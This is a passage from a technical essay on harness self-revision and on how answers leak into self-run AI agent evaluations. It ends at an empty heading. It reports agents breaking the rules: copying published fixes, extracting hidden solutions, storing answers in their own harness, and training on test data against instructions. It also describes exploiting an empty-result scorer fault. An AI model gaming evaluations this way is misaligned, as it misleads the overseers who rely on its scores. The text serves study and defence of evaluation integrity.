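With test feedback, harness evolution again came last on average. Most of its deficit against parallel sampling came from GPT-5.4 mini, and with GPT-5.4 it did slightly better than parallel sampling (89.3% against 87.1%). Wang and colleagues also report that parallel sampling led by much more, 82.0% to 69.7%, when only the final answer was counted. That comparison is less fair to harness evolution, because parallel sampling uses the tests to choose the final answer from five candidates, whereas harness evolution uses them only to choose the harness.

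A better harness could also help with future tasks, which repetition cannot do. To test this, Wang and colleagues revised the harness on 45 tasks, chose a version using 10 others, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score across the three models was 63.2% both before and after the revision. Doubling the budget for Opus did not help either.

With only 34 tasks, each worth 2.9 points in a single run, this test could easily miss a modest gain. A larger test suggests that there is a gain. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Compass*, had GPT-5.4 revise its own harness on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and then tested the revised harness on the other 450. They used both AHE, the revision method that Wang and colleagues had adapted, and their own method, Harness Compass.

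| Method | 50 search tasks | 450 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 54.0 | 51.6 |
| AHE | 63.0 | 54.7 |
| Harness Compass | 66.0 | 60.4 |

AHE kept about a third of its gain on the held-out tasks, and Harness Compass kept nearly three quarters. Harness Compass seems to have kept more mainly because of a rule that forbids edits tied to particular tasks. With this rule alone, the held-out score was 58.4%. When Zhang and colleagues added the agent's own comments on the harness as feedback, the score on the search tasks rose from 62.0% to 66.0%, but the held-out score fell to 55.8%. Combining separately developed edits and discarding doubtful ones then raised the held-out score to 60.4%. *RRSI* (2026) also reports better held-out results from restricting both which edits a model proposes and which the loop keeps.

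Ding and colleagues tried to separate the causes of such gains in 21 cases where revision had clearly raised the score on the search tasks. They first ran the original harness with as much computation as the revised one used, and attributed any improvement to the extra computation. Then they disabled every rule they could find in the revised harness that exploited a peculiarity of the benchmark, and counted the resulting drop in score as overfitting. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. Better design contributed at most the remaining 32%, because they may have missed some overfitting.

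Opus 4.8 revised its own harness in three cases. Its score on multiple-choice mathematics questions rose by 48.6 points, entirely through overfitting. Its score on a test of creative associations rose by 6.9 points, three quarters of which came from extra computation, and its score on SWE-bench Verified did not improve. Testing on held-out tasks from the same benchmark can fail to reveal this overfitting if those tasks share the peculiarity that the harness exploits.

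### Games with unknown rules

Wang and colleagues suspected that a harness can add little on Terminal-Bench, since a shell and a short prompt are enough for most of the tasks that current models can solve. So they also tried harness scaling on games, where an agent has to discover how things work and gets detailed feedback as it plays.

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of visual puzzle games that the agent plays without being told the rules or the goal. The score for each completed level is the square of the ratio of human actions to agent actions, capped slightly above human performance, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%. Wang and colleagues started from a strong human-engineered harness with its memory features switched off, and allowed 2,000 actions per game. They compared keeping this harness fixed with letting the agent write notes, tools and procedures for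 itself as it played.

Over 25 games, this freedom raised the score of Opus 4.8 from 43.3 to 77.5 and that of GPT-5.6 Terra from 21.1 to 38.2. Opus completed 6.2 levels per game instead of 4.5, out of an average of 7.3. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra kept misreading the symbols on the screen. It cleared one of six levels in 1,415 actions when it could revise only its notes. When it could also write tools, it wrote one to compare the symbols and finished the game in 256 actions.

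The gains were smaller on five games from EdgeBench, including one about exploring a dungeon and one about running a theme park. With 12 hours per game, revision raised the best score from 48.3 to 54.7 for Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4. These runs started from Claude Code and Codex, which had fewer obvious faults to fix than a minimal harness.

In both sets of games, the agent revised its harness for one game and was scored on that same game. This is a reasonable way to test the claim that an agent plays an unfamiliar game better if it can rewrite its harness, because the feedback comes from the game itself and would be available in real use. The results don't show that the finished harness would help in any other game.

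### Tasks chosen to respond to the harness

Evo-Bench tests whether a revised harness helps with new tasks. Nine models each rewrote a simple harness, and the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, carried out the tasks in all the main runs. Each model could test its revisions on 160 visible tasks for at most 20 rounds and 48 hours. Huang and colleagues then froze the last version and ran it on the held-out tasks.

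To find tasks on which generally better harnesses do better, they used 12 harnesses developed on a separate set. For each of 2,329 candidate tasks x, they computed

Sens(x) = corr(mₕ(x), Qₕ)

Here mₕ(x) is the score of harness h on the task, Qₕ is its average score on all the other tasks, and the correlation is taken across the 12 harnesses. Huang and colleagues dropped the 397 tasks with a correlation of zero or less, sorted the rest by difficulty, and took the most responsive tasks at each level. They split these at random into visible and held-out tasks, so both sets had the same mix of difficulty.

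The held-out gains differed greatly between domains.

| Domain | Original harness | Nine revised harnesses | Human-engineered harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 11.7 | 24.2 to 46.5 | 46.7 |
| Office work | 38.4 | 37.8 to 41.7 | 43.9 |
| General agent tasks | 48.4 | 48.4 to 59.4 | 56.3 |

The original harness had a shell but no dedicated web search tool, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which came first overall, built one. Search and office work each make up 40% of the overall score, and search accounts for about 13 of the 16.6 points GPT-5.6 Sol gained. In office work, where the agent needs specialised procedures more than an extra tool, two models made the harness slightly worse.

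The human baseline combines three harnesses, one designed for each domain, while each model had to produce a single harness for all three. Two models still beat the baseline on the general tasks. But there are only 64 general tasks, so the difference between 59.4% and 56.3% is two tasks, and Huang and colleagues ran each experiment once. The search gains are far too large for these doubts to matter.

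### Why the two studies reached different results

The studies agree more than their headline results suggest. Both began their main experiments with little more than a shell, and both found large gains only where the agent needed something the harness did not provide. A shell is nearly enough for command-line tasks but a poor way to search the web or compare symbols in a picture. Xu's results fit this pattern. On five benchmarks not used in the revision, GPT-5.6 Sol's harness gained 12.5 points on average, but most of the gain came from one search benchmark. There the seed harness often failed because it passed on more text than the model could take in, and shortening long outputs raised the score from 34% to 90%.

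The choice of tasks widens the difference, because Wang and colleagues used all of Terminal-Bench, including tasks that no change of harness would affect, while Huang and colleagues removed such tasks. Removing them raises the gains in Evo-Bench, but it also makes the benchmark better at distinguishing good harness writers from bad ones. Evo-Bench can also detect much smaller effects because it has 448 held-out tasks, compared with 34 for Wang and colleagues.

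The results in Evo-Bench give no reason to think that the gains disappeared on Terminal-Bench because models were revising their own harnesses. Wang and colleagues had models do this, while most of the models in Evo-Bench wrote for a different and often weaker executor. But Huang and colleagues also tried GLM-5.2 as both writer and executor, and its overall score rose from 38.0 to 48.4. When Qwen 3.7 Max revised the harness for GLM-5.2 instead, the score reached only 42.7. These are single runs.

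Evo-Bench has no matched-budget baseline, so it doesn't answer the first objection by Wang and colleagues. For search, repeated attempts probably would not have closed the gap, since an agent without good search tools is likely to fail in much the same way each time. For office work, the best revised harness gained only 3.3 points, and a few extra attempts in the original harness might have gained as much.

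## How answers leak into a self-run evaluation

Held-out tasks give an accurate score only as long as the tested system can't access their answers. *Contamination* is any route by which answers, or hints specific to the test tasks, reach that system. A model may have seen the answers in training, it may find them during the run, or the harness may already contain them when the run begins. These routes can combine when a model writes its own harness, because it can put anything it remembers or finds into the code, where it can help on every later run.

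Contamination can occur even when the grader works correctly. If an agent copies the official fix for a bug, the tests pass because the fix is correct. The score accurately counts passed tests, but it isn't evidence that the agent can repair such bugs by itself.

### Answers remembered from training

The bug reports in SWE-bench and their fixes are on the public web, where developers collect training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test of how much models remember. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the reference fix and the tests, then had 15 turns to get details from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. One judge model rated how much task-specific information each reply added, and another checked the worst cases to make sure GPT-5 had not given away the answer in its question.

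All three models in the test reproduced the fix or the exact wording of the description for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both when given only a task's label. OpenAI published examples but did not report how often this happened, so we can't tell from the test how many points memorization adds to a score.

A model can reproduce a whole patch from memory, or just a detail that the task description leaves out. In one task from Django, a web framework, the tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the description does not mention. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and in its reasoning it recalled that Django had added edit_only in about version 4.1. It also solved 30 other tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible.

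Such a success is one of the few signs that a model remembered a patch. Another is a patch that repeats the original programmer's comment word for word. Usually there is no sign, because a remembered patch looks like any other good patch.

An evaluator can't remove a memorized answer from a model at test time. Developers can filter benchmark files out of the training data beforehand, helped by *canary strings*, unusual sequences of characters that benchmark authors put in the files to make them easy to find. Evaluators can also use private tasks, or tasks written after the model's training. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. The same probing found fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, and no model recited a complete fix.

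Memory is a bigger problem in a self-run evaluation because the creator, as well as the executor, may remember the benchmark. A creator that does could write instructions that suit the benchmark's tasks, and those instructions would help even an executor that had never seen the tasks.

### Answers found during the run

SWE-bench Pro also consists of bugs that someone has already fixed, and an agent with web access can look for the fix. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured how often this happens. Jain works at Cursor, which makes a coding agent and its own model, Composer 2.5. An auditing agent read 731 runs by Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, without being told which had passed. In 57% of the runs, Opus had found the fix on the public web and copied it almost verbatim. In 9%, it had found the fix in the project's version history, which came with the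 task and included changes made after the bug report.

Of the runs that passed, 63% had retrieved the fix. Jain then repeated the benchmark with the history removed and network access limited to downloading software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

The 63% share of copied answers greatly overstates how much copying raised the score. Out of 100 tasks, Opus solved about 87, about 55 of them with a retrieved fix. If all 55 had depended on retrieval, the score would have dropped to about 32%. It dropped 14 points, to 73%, so Opus could apparently solve roughly three quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer. The 14-point drop isn't an exact measure of the inflation either, because some of it may come from missing documentation that a programmer would normally consult, and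 some of the remaining 73% may come from memory.

Leaks can also change a ranking. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, Composer 2.5 scored higher than Opus 4.6 in the open setup (79.2% to 76.3%) but lower in the closed one (71.6% to 76.1%).

Jain noticed more attempts to retrieve answers when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. A creator that writes its own harness also writes that prompt. If it then revises the harness based on the score, any change that makes the executor search for published fixes will look like an improvement, and the loop will tend to keep it even if the creator didn't intend this.

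If the evaluator keeps the full record of a run, retrieval is easy to see because each search is a logged command. Without the record, the first sign may be a score that looks too good. The company Poolside saw its model jump to first place on a SWE-bench Pro leaderboard, ahead of much larger models, with no similar jump on other benchmarks. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* traces the jump to version history in the task files. After removing that history, Poolside found other ways agents got around the tasks and concluded that changes to the benchmark could not stop all of them.

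Programmers normally look things up, so evaluators need a rule for when doing so counts as contamination. NIST uses the term "solution contamination" for information beyond what the evaluators intended the agent to have and what it would have in the real situation the task imitates. For example, a programmer fixing a new bug can read the manual but can't download a fix that hasn't been released yet.

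How an evaluator counts runs in which the model cheated can largely determine the result. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had run in the same agent harness. METR expresses its results as a *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model extracted hidden solutions and exploited faults in the test environment, and that its time horizon ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours depending on how METR counted those runs. METR considers none of these estimates reliable.

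### Answers and hints in the harness

The organisers of Terminal-Bench have published cases in which agents had access to the answers. One company had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent program. Another had uploaded each task's test files as part of the setup, which it said was an accident. A third agent, ForgeCode, began its runs by writing itself a file of instructions. In several runs, it downloaded the solution from the web and put it in that file, making the answer part of its own harness. The organisers changed the scores of those runs to zero.

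A stored answer raises the score only on the task it answers. Someone reading the harness code can find traces of it, unless the code is encrypted. Even then, the record of the run may show a correct solution with no work leading up to it. Terminal-Bench now requires records for all passing runs and has a model check them.

Hints are harder to recognise than answers. In *Sol loves to cheat*, the developer jumploops (2026) describes building a harness in which a supervising agent gives work to Codex agents. One Terminal-Bench task requires a function with two inputs, and GPT-5.6 Sol kept writing it with one, so the developer tried telling it to accept the broadest interface it could. That instruction was added because of one task, but it reads like general advice, and a search for text copied from the task would not find it.

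The same account shows how hard it is to tell what caused a high score. With GPT-5.5, the harness solved 89.9% of Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with a published 83.8% for plain Codex. When the developer ran plain Codex again, it scored 88.8%, one task behind the harness. After the switch to Sol and many changes to the harness, the score reached 94%, and the developer then discovered that Sol had started to cheat. The developer also felt that the work on the prompts had come "way too close to benchmark hacking".

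For comparison, Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists Sol at 85.8% in Terminus 2, a harness built by people. The difference is about seven tasks out of 89. A better harness, hints, selection among versions and cheating could each account for some of them, and a reader would need the code and the run records to tell which did.

The best protection against hints is to freeze the harness before choosing the test tasks, and to take those tasks from a different source than the development tasks. An evaluator can also disable a suspicious instruction and run the harness again, as Ding and colleagues did to measure overfitting. If the score drops on one task and stays the same on the rest, the instruction was a hint for that task.

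### The Meta-Agent Challenge

*The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation designed to keep answers away from a model while it builds an agent. The tested model, or *meta-agent*, has 12 or 24 hours, depending on the domain, to write a program that solves the tasks by calling another model. The program calls Qwen3-8B for mathematics, science and competitive programming, and Claude Haiku 4.5 for software repair and command-line work.

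The meta-agent works in one container, and the answers are in a second one that it can't read. To try out a version of its program, the meta-agent submits it to the second container, which runs it on a development set and reports the accuracy and which problems the program got right. All calls to the executor pass through a proxy that enforces a budget. The test tasks are separate from the development tasks, and running them requires a secret code that enters the meta-agent's container only after the development time ends.

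Even a list of right and wrong verdicts leaks information about the answers, because a program could keep guessing until it got one right. An auditing agent therefore reads the code and logs of every finished run to check for repeated guessing, stored answers, use of forbidden models and tampering with the grader.

The table shows the best meta-agent in each domain, averaged over three runs.

| Domain | Source of the test tasks | Baseline built by people | Best meta-agent |
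|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AIME 2024–2025 | 73.3 | 78.3 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 59.7 | 57.2 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Competitive programming | LiveCodeBench | 55.5 | 55.7 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Software repair | SWE-bench Verified | 63.7 | 60.9 (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| Command-line work | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 32.6 | 39.3 (Claude Opus 4.7) |

Of the 39 combinations of meta-agent and domain, 5 beat the baseline. Three were in mathematics and programming contests, where the baseline appears to be a minimal agent with a standard prompt. The other two were Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on command-line work, where the baseline in the table is Terminus 2. For command-line work and software repair, Lu and colleagues also ran a second human-engineered harness, OpenHands, which scored lower than Terminus 2 on both. Two more combinations beat OpenHands: Opus 4.7 on software repair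 (60.9% to 54.4%) and, narrowly, Sonnet 4.6 on command-line work (29.6% to 28.5%).

Results also varied widely between runs. Sonnet 4.6 scored 56.5%, 58.5% and 0% in science. Lu and colleagues attribute several of the zero scores to programs that ran out of time without saving partial answers.

To test the auditing agent, Lu and colleagues needed runs that broke the rules. They first told models to find and exploit weaknesses in the evaluation, but the models almost always refused. So they gave the meta-agent an ordinary assignment but withheld the key that its program needed to call the executor. The meta-agent broke the rules in seven of eight such runs and produced a legitimate program without the key in the other.

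Lu and colleagues chose this setup to provoke violations, so the rate of seven out of eight doesn't estimate how often they happen in normal use. The auditing agent flagged five of the 117 ordinary runs. The difference suggests that a broken or impossible setup encourages cheating, and a model that builds its own infrastructure will produce broken setups fairly often.

The auditing agent agreed with a human reviewer on all eight runs. This is encouraging, but with only eight runs, the true error rate could still be as high as about 31% (at 95% confidence). Seven of the eight runs were violations, so the trial provides almost no evidence about false alarms, and violations under such pressure may be easier to spot than subtle ones. The auditing agent also ran on Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, so that model audited its own runs.

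In the most serious leak, GPT-5.3-Codex extracted the answers to all 591 development questions in the science domain. The auditing agent found this when it reviewed the run. The leak did not include the test answers, and Lu and colleagues report that none of the five flagged runs gained a higher test score by breaking the rules.

At least three of the flagged runs were by GPT-5.3-Codex. They scored 1.7% in mathematics, 6.0% in software repair and 13.5% in command-line work, each below the model's unflagged runs in the same domain. An evaluator who looked only for suspiciously high scores would have missed all three.

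Separating the containers leaves one large gap, because a meta-agent could write details it remembers about the test tasks into its program without accessing the second container. All the tasks come from public benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI found that every model it probed had memorized material from that benchmark. The audit searches for stored answers but would be less likely to notice a remembered hint.

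### When the model also makes the training data

A model can put answers into another model's training data as well as into a harness. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on one graphics processor to train a small model for a particular benchmark. The agents chose the data and the method, wrote the training code, and could run the benchmark's scoring script as often as they liked. The rules forbade training on the test data. A judge, GPT-5.1 Codex, read the code afterwards, and any run it flagged received the untrained model's score.

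The best agent, Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models and 51.1% for the versions their developers had trained. In the abstract of a later version of *PostTrainBench*, the best score is 27.9%.

Agents often wrote in their logs that they must not use test data, and some used it anyway. An audit of the newer agents produced 23 flags for contamination, spread over five agents. The methods ranged from crude to subtle:

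- MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of a science benchmark and repeated them ten times, with a code comment saying that this was to overfit.
- Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 copied test problems into their scripts as supposedly synthetic examples. In one case Opus also renamed the functions and left everything else the same.
- Opus 4.6 studied which test items its model had failed and generated training examples for those failures.
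- Opus 4.6 also used a public dataset that contains problems derived from the test.

In documented cases, a model has written answers into its own work against explicit instructions. Opus 4.6 received 12 flags in 84 runs. Eight of those flags came from the 12 runs on HumanEval, a test of short Python functions, so if each flag belongs to a different run, two thirds of the HumanEval runs were contaminated.

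Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to break the rules. Their data support this only weakly, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and was never flagged.

Some contamination may have been accidental. The function-calling benchmark BFCL stores its test questions online under the name "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on them, apparently without noticing that they were test questions. This happened with three of the four small models. The same agent produced one of the study's most striking results, a small Gemma model that scored 89% on BFCL against 67% for Google's own version. The judge evidently did not flag that run, so confidence in the result depends on how often the judge misses contamination, which Rank and colleagues did not measure.

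### Checking a filter that the tested model wrote

An agent may try to prevent leaks by writing a decontamination filter, which is code that removes test items from the training data. In one PostTrainBench run, Opus 4.5 trained a model for HumanEval and, without being asked, wrote a filter that discarded any text defining a function with one of about 70 listed names. The precaution was sensible but inadequate, because HumanEval has 164 problems and the filter matched only exact names. It would have missed copies with renamed functions, like the ones Opus 4.6 made in another run.

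A filter is based on its author's idea of contamination. An agent that doesn't realise BFCL's "train" file contains the test will not write a filter to exclude that file, and an agent that intends to use test items can write a filter that misses them. In both cases the log will show that the data passed a decontamination step, which may reassure a reader more than having no filter would.

*AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a system for automated training, had its agent check its data for leaks before each round of training. After each round, the agent ran the benchmark, saved 15 random examples with their questions and correct answers, and planned new data around the failures it had seen. With GPT-5.4, this raised the PostTrainBench score from 23.2% to 26.9%. PostTrainBench's rules allow agents to view the questions, but Rank and colleagues count data generated from specific test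 failures as contamination. When the same agent plans data from its failures and checks for leaks, it decides for itself which data counts as contaminated.

An independent check can be fairly simple. Before the filter runs, someone who holds the test set plants test items in the data, some verbatim, some with changed names and some reworded, then counts how many of each kind survive. Planting a few harmless items that resemble the test will show whether the filter also deletes too much. The evaluator should then search the data that the training program actually loaded, because the agent may have applied the filter to only one of several files. Searching for long runs of shared words would find the renamed functions, because their descriptions stay the same, but would miss a thorough paraphrase.

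### What the usual safeguards leave open

Canary strings work only when developers look for them and the copied text still contains them. The original Django repository contains the fixes but wouldn't be expected to contain SWE-bench's canary string. Paraphrases, discussions and derived datasets can also omit the string. Canary strings also don't stop an agent from finding the answer during a run.

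Fresh tasks keep a model from answering from memory, but it may still be able to find the answers. Superconductor, a company that sells a workspace for coding agents, built a benchmark from its own code. *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench*, by Rajendhran, reports that agents recovered the solutions from the version history and from the company's record of accepted changes. Fresh tasks from the same source as the old ones also don't protect against hints about the benchmark's format or conventions.

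Isolation closes off the web and the version history, but it can't remove what the model remembers or what the harness already contains. It also tends to have gaps. Jain describes the network restriction as a best-effort control, and the package sites it leaves open may offer a later release of the same software with the bug fixed. In another of Jain's examples, the test environment included a newer version of the program under repair. When the agent couldn't reproduce the bug, it inferred that a fix existed and went looking for it.

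Reading the run records can catch some of the leaks that get through, and NIST recommends that evaluators do this and share what they find. But NIST also warns that its own review tool can miss cases, so a report that finds no problems doesn't prove that the run was clean. Review is most likely to miss remembered answers, because the model can use them without running a command that would appear in the log.

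## Tasks and scoring code written by the model

Hiding the answers from a model protects a score only if the answers are right. A model that writes its own test tasks usually also writes the reference answers and the scoring code, and ordinary users now ask models to do this. The developer Simon Willison, who helped build a small evaluation tool called smevals, instructs users to have a coding agent read the manual and then tell the agent to build the test suite.

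### A wrong solution that passes its test

Suppose that a shop asks a model for a function, can_return(day), that decides whether a customer can still send an item back. The whole specification is one sentence: "Customers can return an item until day 30 after delivery." The shop means that day 30 is the last day for returns. The model takes the sentence to mean that returns have ended by day 30, and it writes this solution and this test:

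```
def can_return(day):
    return day < 30

assert can_return(29) == True
assert can_return(30) == False
assert can_return(31) == False
```

The solution passes, but it turns away every customer who comes on day 30.

| Day | What the shop wants | Model's solution | Model's test expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 30 | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |
| 31 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

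The test covers both sides of the boundary and runs every line of the solution, so its line coverage is 100%. But coverage only measures which lines ran, and as *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) points out, it does not reveal whether the expected values are right. Mutation testing, usually a stricter method, makes small changes to a program and counts how many of them make the tests fail. One standard change would turn "<" into "<=" here. The test would then fail, which would improve its score, even though the changed program is the one the shop wanted.

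If the model turns this into a benchmark task, its reference answer for day 30 will also be "refuse". The reference answer, the test and the solution all agree because they come from the same reading of one sentence. The model that wrote the task wrongly passes, and a model that understood what the shop meant wrongly fails, so the mistake distorts both scores in a comparison between them.

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, call this a common-mode failure, an engineering term for several parts failing together from one cause. Having a second model write the test may not prevent it, since two models trained on similar text can misread a sentence in the same way. Only information about what the shop wants can settle which reading is correct, which is why *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) concludes that writing a correct specification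 still needs a human.

A model can at least notice when a specification leaves a question open. Sion and April deliberately left five points open in the specification of a small document and payment service. One was whether an empty string is a valid key for a payment request. A model that wrote tests from the specification before seeing any code raised this point in 8 of 10 runs, while the model that had built the service never raised it.

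### How often code and tests are wrong together

*TDD-Agent* (2026) describes a coding agent that alternates between writing tests and writing code. In most of its failures, the final code passed the agent's own tests but failed the project's held-out tests. This is partly because the agent has to decide whether the test or the code is wrong when a test fails. It may change correct code to satisfy a mistaken test, or discard a valid test and keep faulty code, and either choice removes the failure that showed something was wrong. The review *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) warns that automatic filters can also hide faults, because dropping tests that fail on the current program can discard exactly those that expose its faults.

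When a model writes its tests also matters. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) found that tests a model wrote after seeing faulty code had a fault detection rate of only 14%, significantly lower than tests written independently.

Tests that a model writes without seeing the code can still be wrong. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had four models write test suites from the specification alone. They ran each suite on a correct implementation by human developers and on wrong implementations of the same request. Depending on the model, the suites accepted the correct code in 30 to 56% of cases and rejected 13 to 84% of the wrong code. Between 11 and 24% of the suites could not run, which may explain some of the rejections of correct code.

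In another of their experiments, ten models inspected finished implementations and could write tests for them. Each wrong implementation was paired with a correct one by the same author. The models' tests rejected the wrong version and accepted the correct one in only 2 to 13% of pairs. The cases were difficult because the wrong versions came from runs in which an agent had submitted the work as finished.

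Sion and April's results look much better. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services, and its final programs passed all the hidden tests in all 15 runs. Because the programs were correct, the experiment could not reveal a misreading shared by code and tests, but it did show that the tests were incomplete. Sion and April checked the tests against 46 faulty versions of the services, most of them written by other models. The builder's own tests caught 85.1% of the faults. The same model caught 95.4% when it worked in a new conversation, writing tests first from the specification and then from the code.

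The faults that made the difference were subtle. For example, the builder correctly made the key that prevents double payments specific to the user, not the login session, but it never tested this. If someone later broke that rule, all its tests would still pass. Some of the improvement may come from extra effort, because the new tests used about 126,000 additional tokens. GPT-5.5, from another developer, caught only 85.1% in the same role. With one pair of models, we can't tell whether using a model from a different developer adds nothing or GPT-5.5 was worse at this job.

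The two studies also seem to disagree about how often models write wrong tests. Sion and April found that only 0.7 to 2.3% of the independent tests were truly wrong, whereas Cuadron and Gupta's suites rejected correct code about half the time or more. But Sion and April's percentages are for single tests, and one wrong test is enough to fail a solution. If each test has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, a suite of 30 tests accepts correct code with probability

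0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55

Sion and April's own data contain the same effect. Only 0.7% of the tests from Sonnet's new conversation were wrong, but a rule that required a program to pass all of them would have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs.

### Common faults in scoring code

The code that runs the tests and records the result can be wrong even when the tests are good. Some common faults are easy to introduce by accident.

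**A scorer can count crashes as passes.** It might search the test output for the word "failed" and pass everything else. A program that crashes before the first test would then pass, because its output doesn't contain that word. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) reports a similar fault in an early scorer for HumanEval. The scorer could define the test function without calling it, so programs could pass without being tested.

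**Credit for empty output.** In Python, the empty string counts as part of every string, so a scorer that checks whether the answer occurs in the reference text will accept a blank answer to every question. A scorer that checks whether every test passed can also accept an empty list of results, because the check is true when there are no results.

**Some tests are too weak to reject wrong work.** A test may check that a function returns a list but not check the list's contents. The untested payment rule is a less obvious example.

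**Parsing can reject correct work.** The scorer has to extract the answer from the model's output and compare it with the expected one, and it can fail at either step. MBPP, a set of short Python problems, doesn't tell the model what to name its function, but the tests call the function by a specific name. Fetanat gave a small Qwen model 128 attempts at each problem, and it solved 12.45% of the problems at least once. When the prompt included the function name, the model solved 79.38% in a new set of attempts.

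The older of Terminal-Bench's two runners contained the empty-list fault. It marked a task as solved if every recorded test result was a pass, even when there were no results. *Improving a Coding Agent Harness*, published by the developer joe-b-security in April 2026, describes finding the fault with the help of Claude Opus, which used a few targeted searches to narrow about 13,000 lines of the benchmark's code to a handful of functions. The developer then built an agent that prevented the tests from running. The runner marked all ten tasks in the trial as solved, although the agent's 9-billion-parameter model had done nothing in the test environment.

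This took deliberate preparation, since an ordinary wrong solution leaves failed tests in the record. The same runner also counted skipped tests as passes, so a task could count as solved without any bad intent if a missing package caused all its tests to be skipped. Harbor, the newer runner, reads the score from a file, so it doesn't have the empty-list fault. A scorer that does read a list of results can avoid that fault by comparing the number of results with the number of tests.

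### Five checks of a scorer

An evaluator can find most of these faults by submitting answers whose correct scores are known. The table lists the minimal checks in a sensible order for running them.

| Check | What the evaluator submits | Right outcome | What it detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank answer | Nothing, for every task | No passes | Credit for empty output, or for an empty list of results |
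| Known right answer | A trusted solution, put through every parsing step | All pass | Parsing that rejects right work, wrong reference answers, a broken environment |
| Known wrong answer | A plausible answer with a known error | No passes | Weak tests and overly generous matching |
| Deliberately broken solution | The trusted solution with one fault added, or a program that crashes or exits early | No passes | Crashes counted as passes, and behaviour that no test covers |
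| Repeat run | The same saved outputs again | Identical scores | Random elements, old stored results, dependence on outside services |

The blank answer comes first because it requires no knowledge of the tasks and takes only minutes. No single check is sufficient. A scorer that fails everything correctly rejects blank, wrong and broken answers, and a scorer that passes everything correctly accepts right answers. Both also give the same results on a repeat run.

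Who supplies the known right answer also matters. If the model in the shop example submits its own function, the function passes the test and the misunderstanding stays hidden. A function written by someone at the shop would accept returns on day 30 and fail the test, and somebody would have to find out why.

Fetanat's test runner is designed to guard against false passes. It runs the model's code together with the benchmark's tests and writes a success signal only after the tests have finished. Any run without the signal is a failure, even if the program exits normally. Before the model's code starts, the runner also stores a copy of the function that writes the result, which makes it harder for that code to produce a false pass by changing Python's output functions. Fetanat notes that this would not stop a determined attacker.

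The runner passed all 421 reference solutions from HumanEval and MBPP. It rejected every bad program that Fetanat tried, including programs that returned nothing, exited early without an error or forged the success signal. The runner's scores were 0.6 to 2.6 points higher than those of the study's previous scorer, which could not process the tests for eleven HumanEval problems and gave all eleven a zero.

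Yet the same runner produced the score of 12.45% on MBPP. The reference solutions use the function names that the tests expect, so their perfect result didn't reveal that the prompt left those names out. Running a benchmark's own solutions tests the scorer, but not whether the prompt includes what the tests require. Correct solutions written by people who had seen only the prompt would have exposed the problem.

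Fetanat's main result shows the value of testing a scorer on deliberately broken solutions. Two further-trained versions of the Qwen model wrote invalid Python in 63% and 67% of their attempts, mostly because of an extra closing bracket. A larger Qwen model judged the code by reading it, without running it. The score was the share of problems for which this judge approved at least one of 32 attempts, and it was only about 3 points lower than in an earlier run in which almost all the code was valid.

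To test the judge directly, Fetanat added an extra bracket to almost every answer from the original model, so that none of the code could run. The score from running the code fell to zero, while the judge's score fell only from 96.2% to 91.9%. The judge approved 60.2% of the broken answers, down from 84.1% before the change, but with 32 attempts, a problem needs only one mistaken approval to count as solved. Fetanat recommends that evaluators report the share of answers that are valid Python alongside any judge's score, since a parser can check this without running the code.

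### Finding out which part is wrong

When a known right answer fails, the fault may be in the test, the reference, the specification or the program that runs them. Sion and April learned this from their own mistake. They counted 323 of the independent tests as invalid because they failed on the reference program, but 282 of these failed because the evaluation harness called every test function without its inputs. The clue was the builder's objection that the reported errors had nothing to do with its program.

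*TestSuiteBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well coding agents write tests, sorts such failures into four groups: the agent misread the specification, the specification was incomplete, the specification contradicted the reference program, or the test crashed before it checked anything. The groups are useful because each needs a different repair. A crash, for instance, gives no evidence about the specification, and an evaluator who changes the specification in response may introduce a new fault.

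Models can help with this search. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, had models compare each task's specification, reference solution and scoring code to find contradictions. People write faulty tasks too. In ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of scientific programming, the models found 12 faults that the benchmark's authors confirmed, some of which made tasks unsolvable. But this method works poorly when all the parts repeat the same mistake, because only the ambiguous sentence is left to find.

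### Whether models run these checks unprompted

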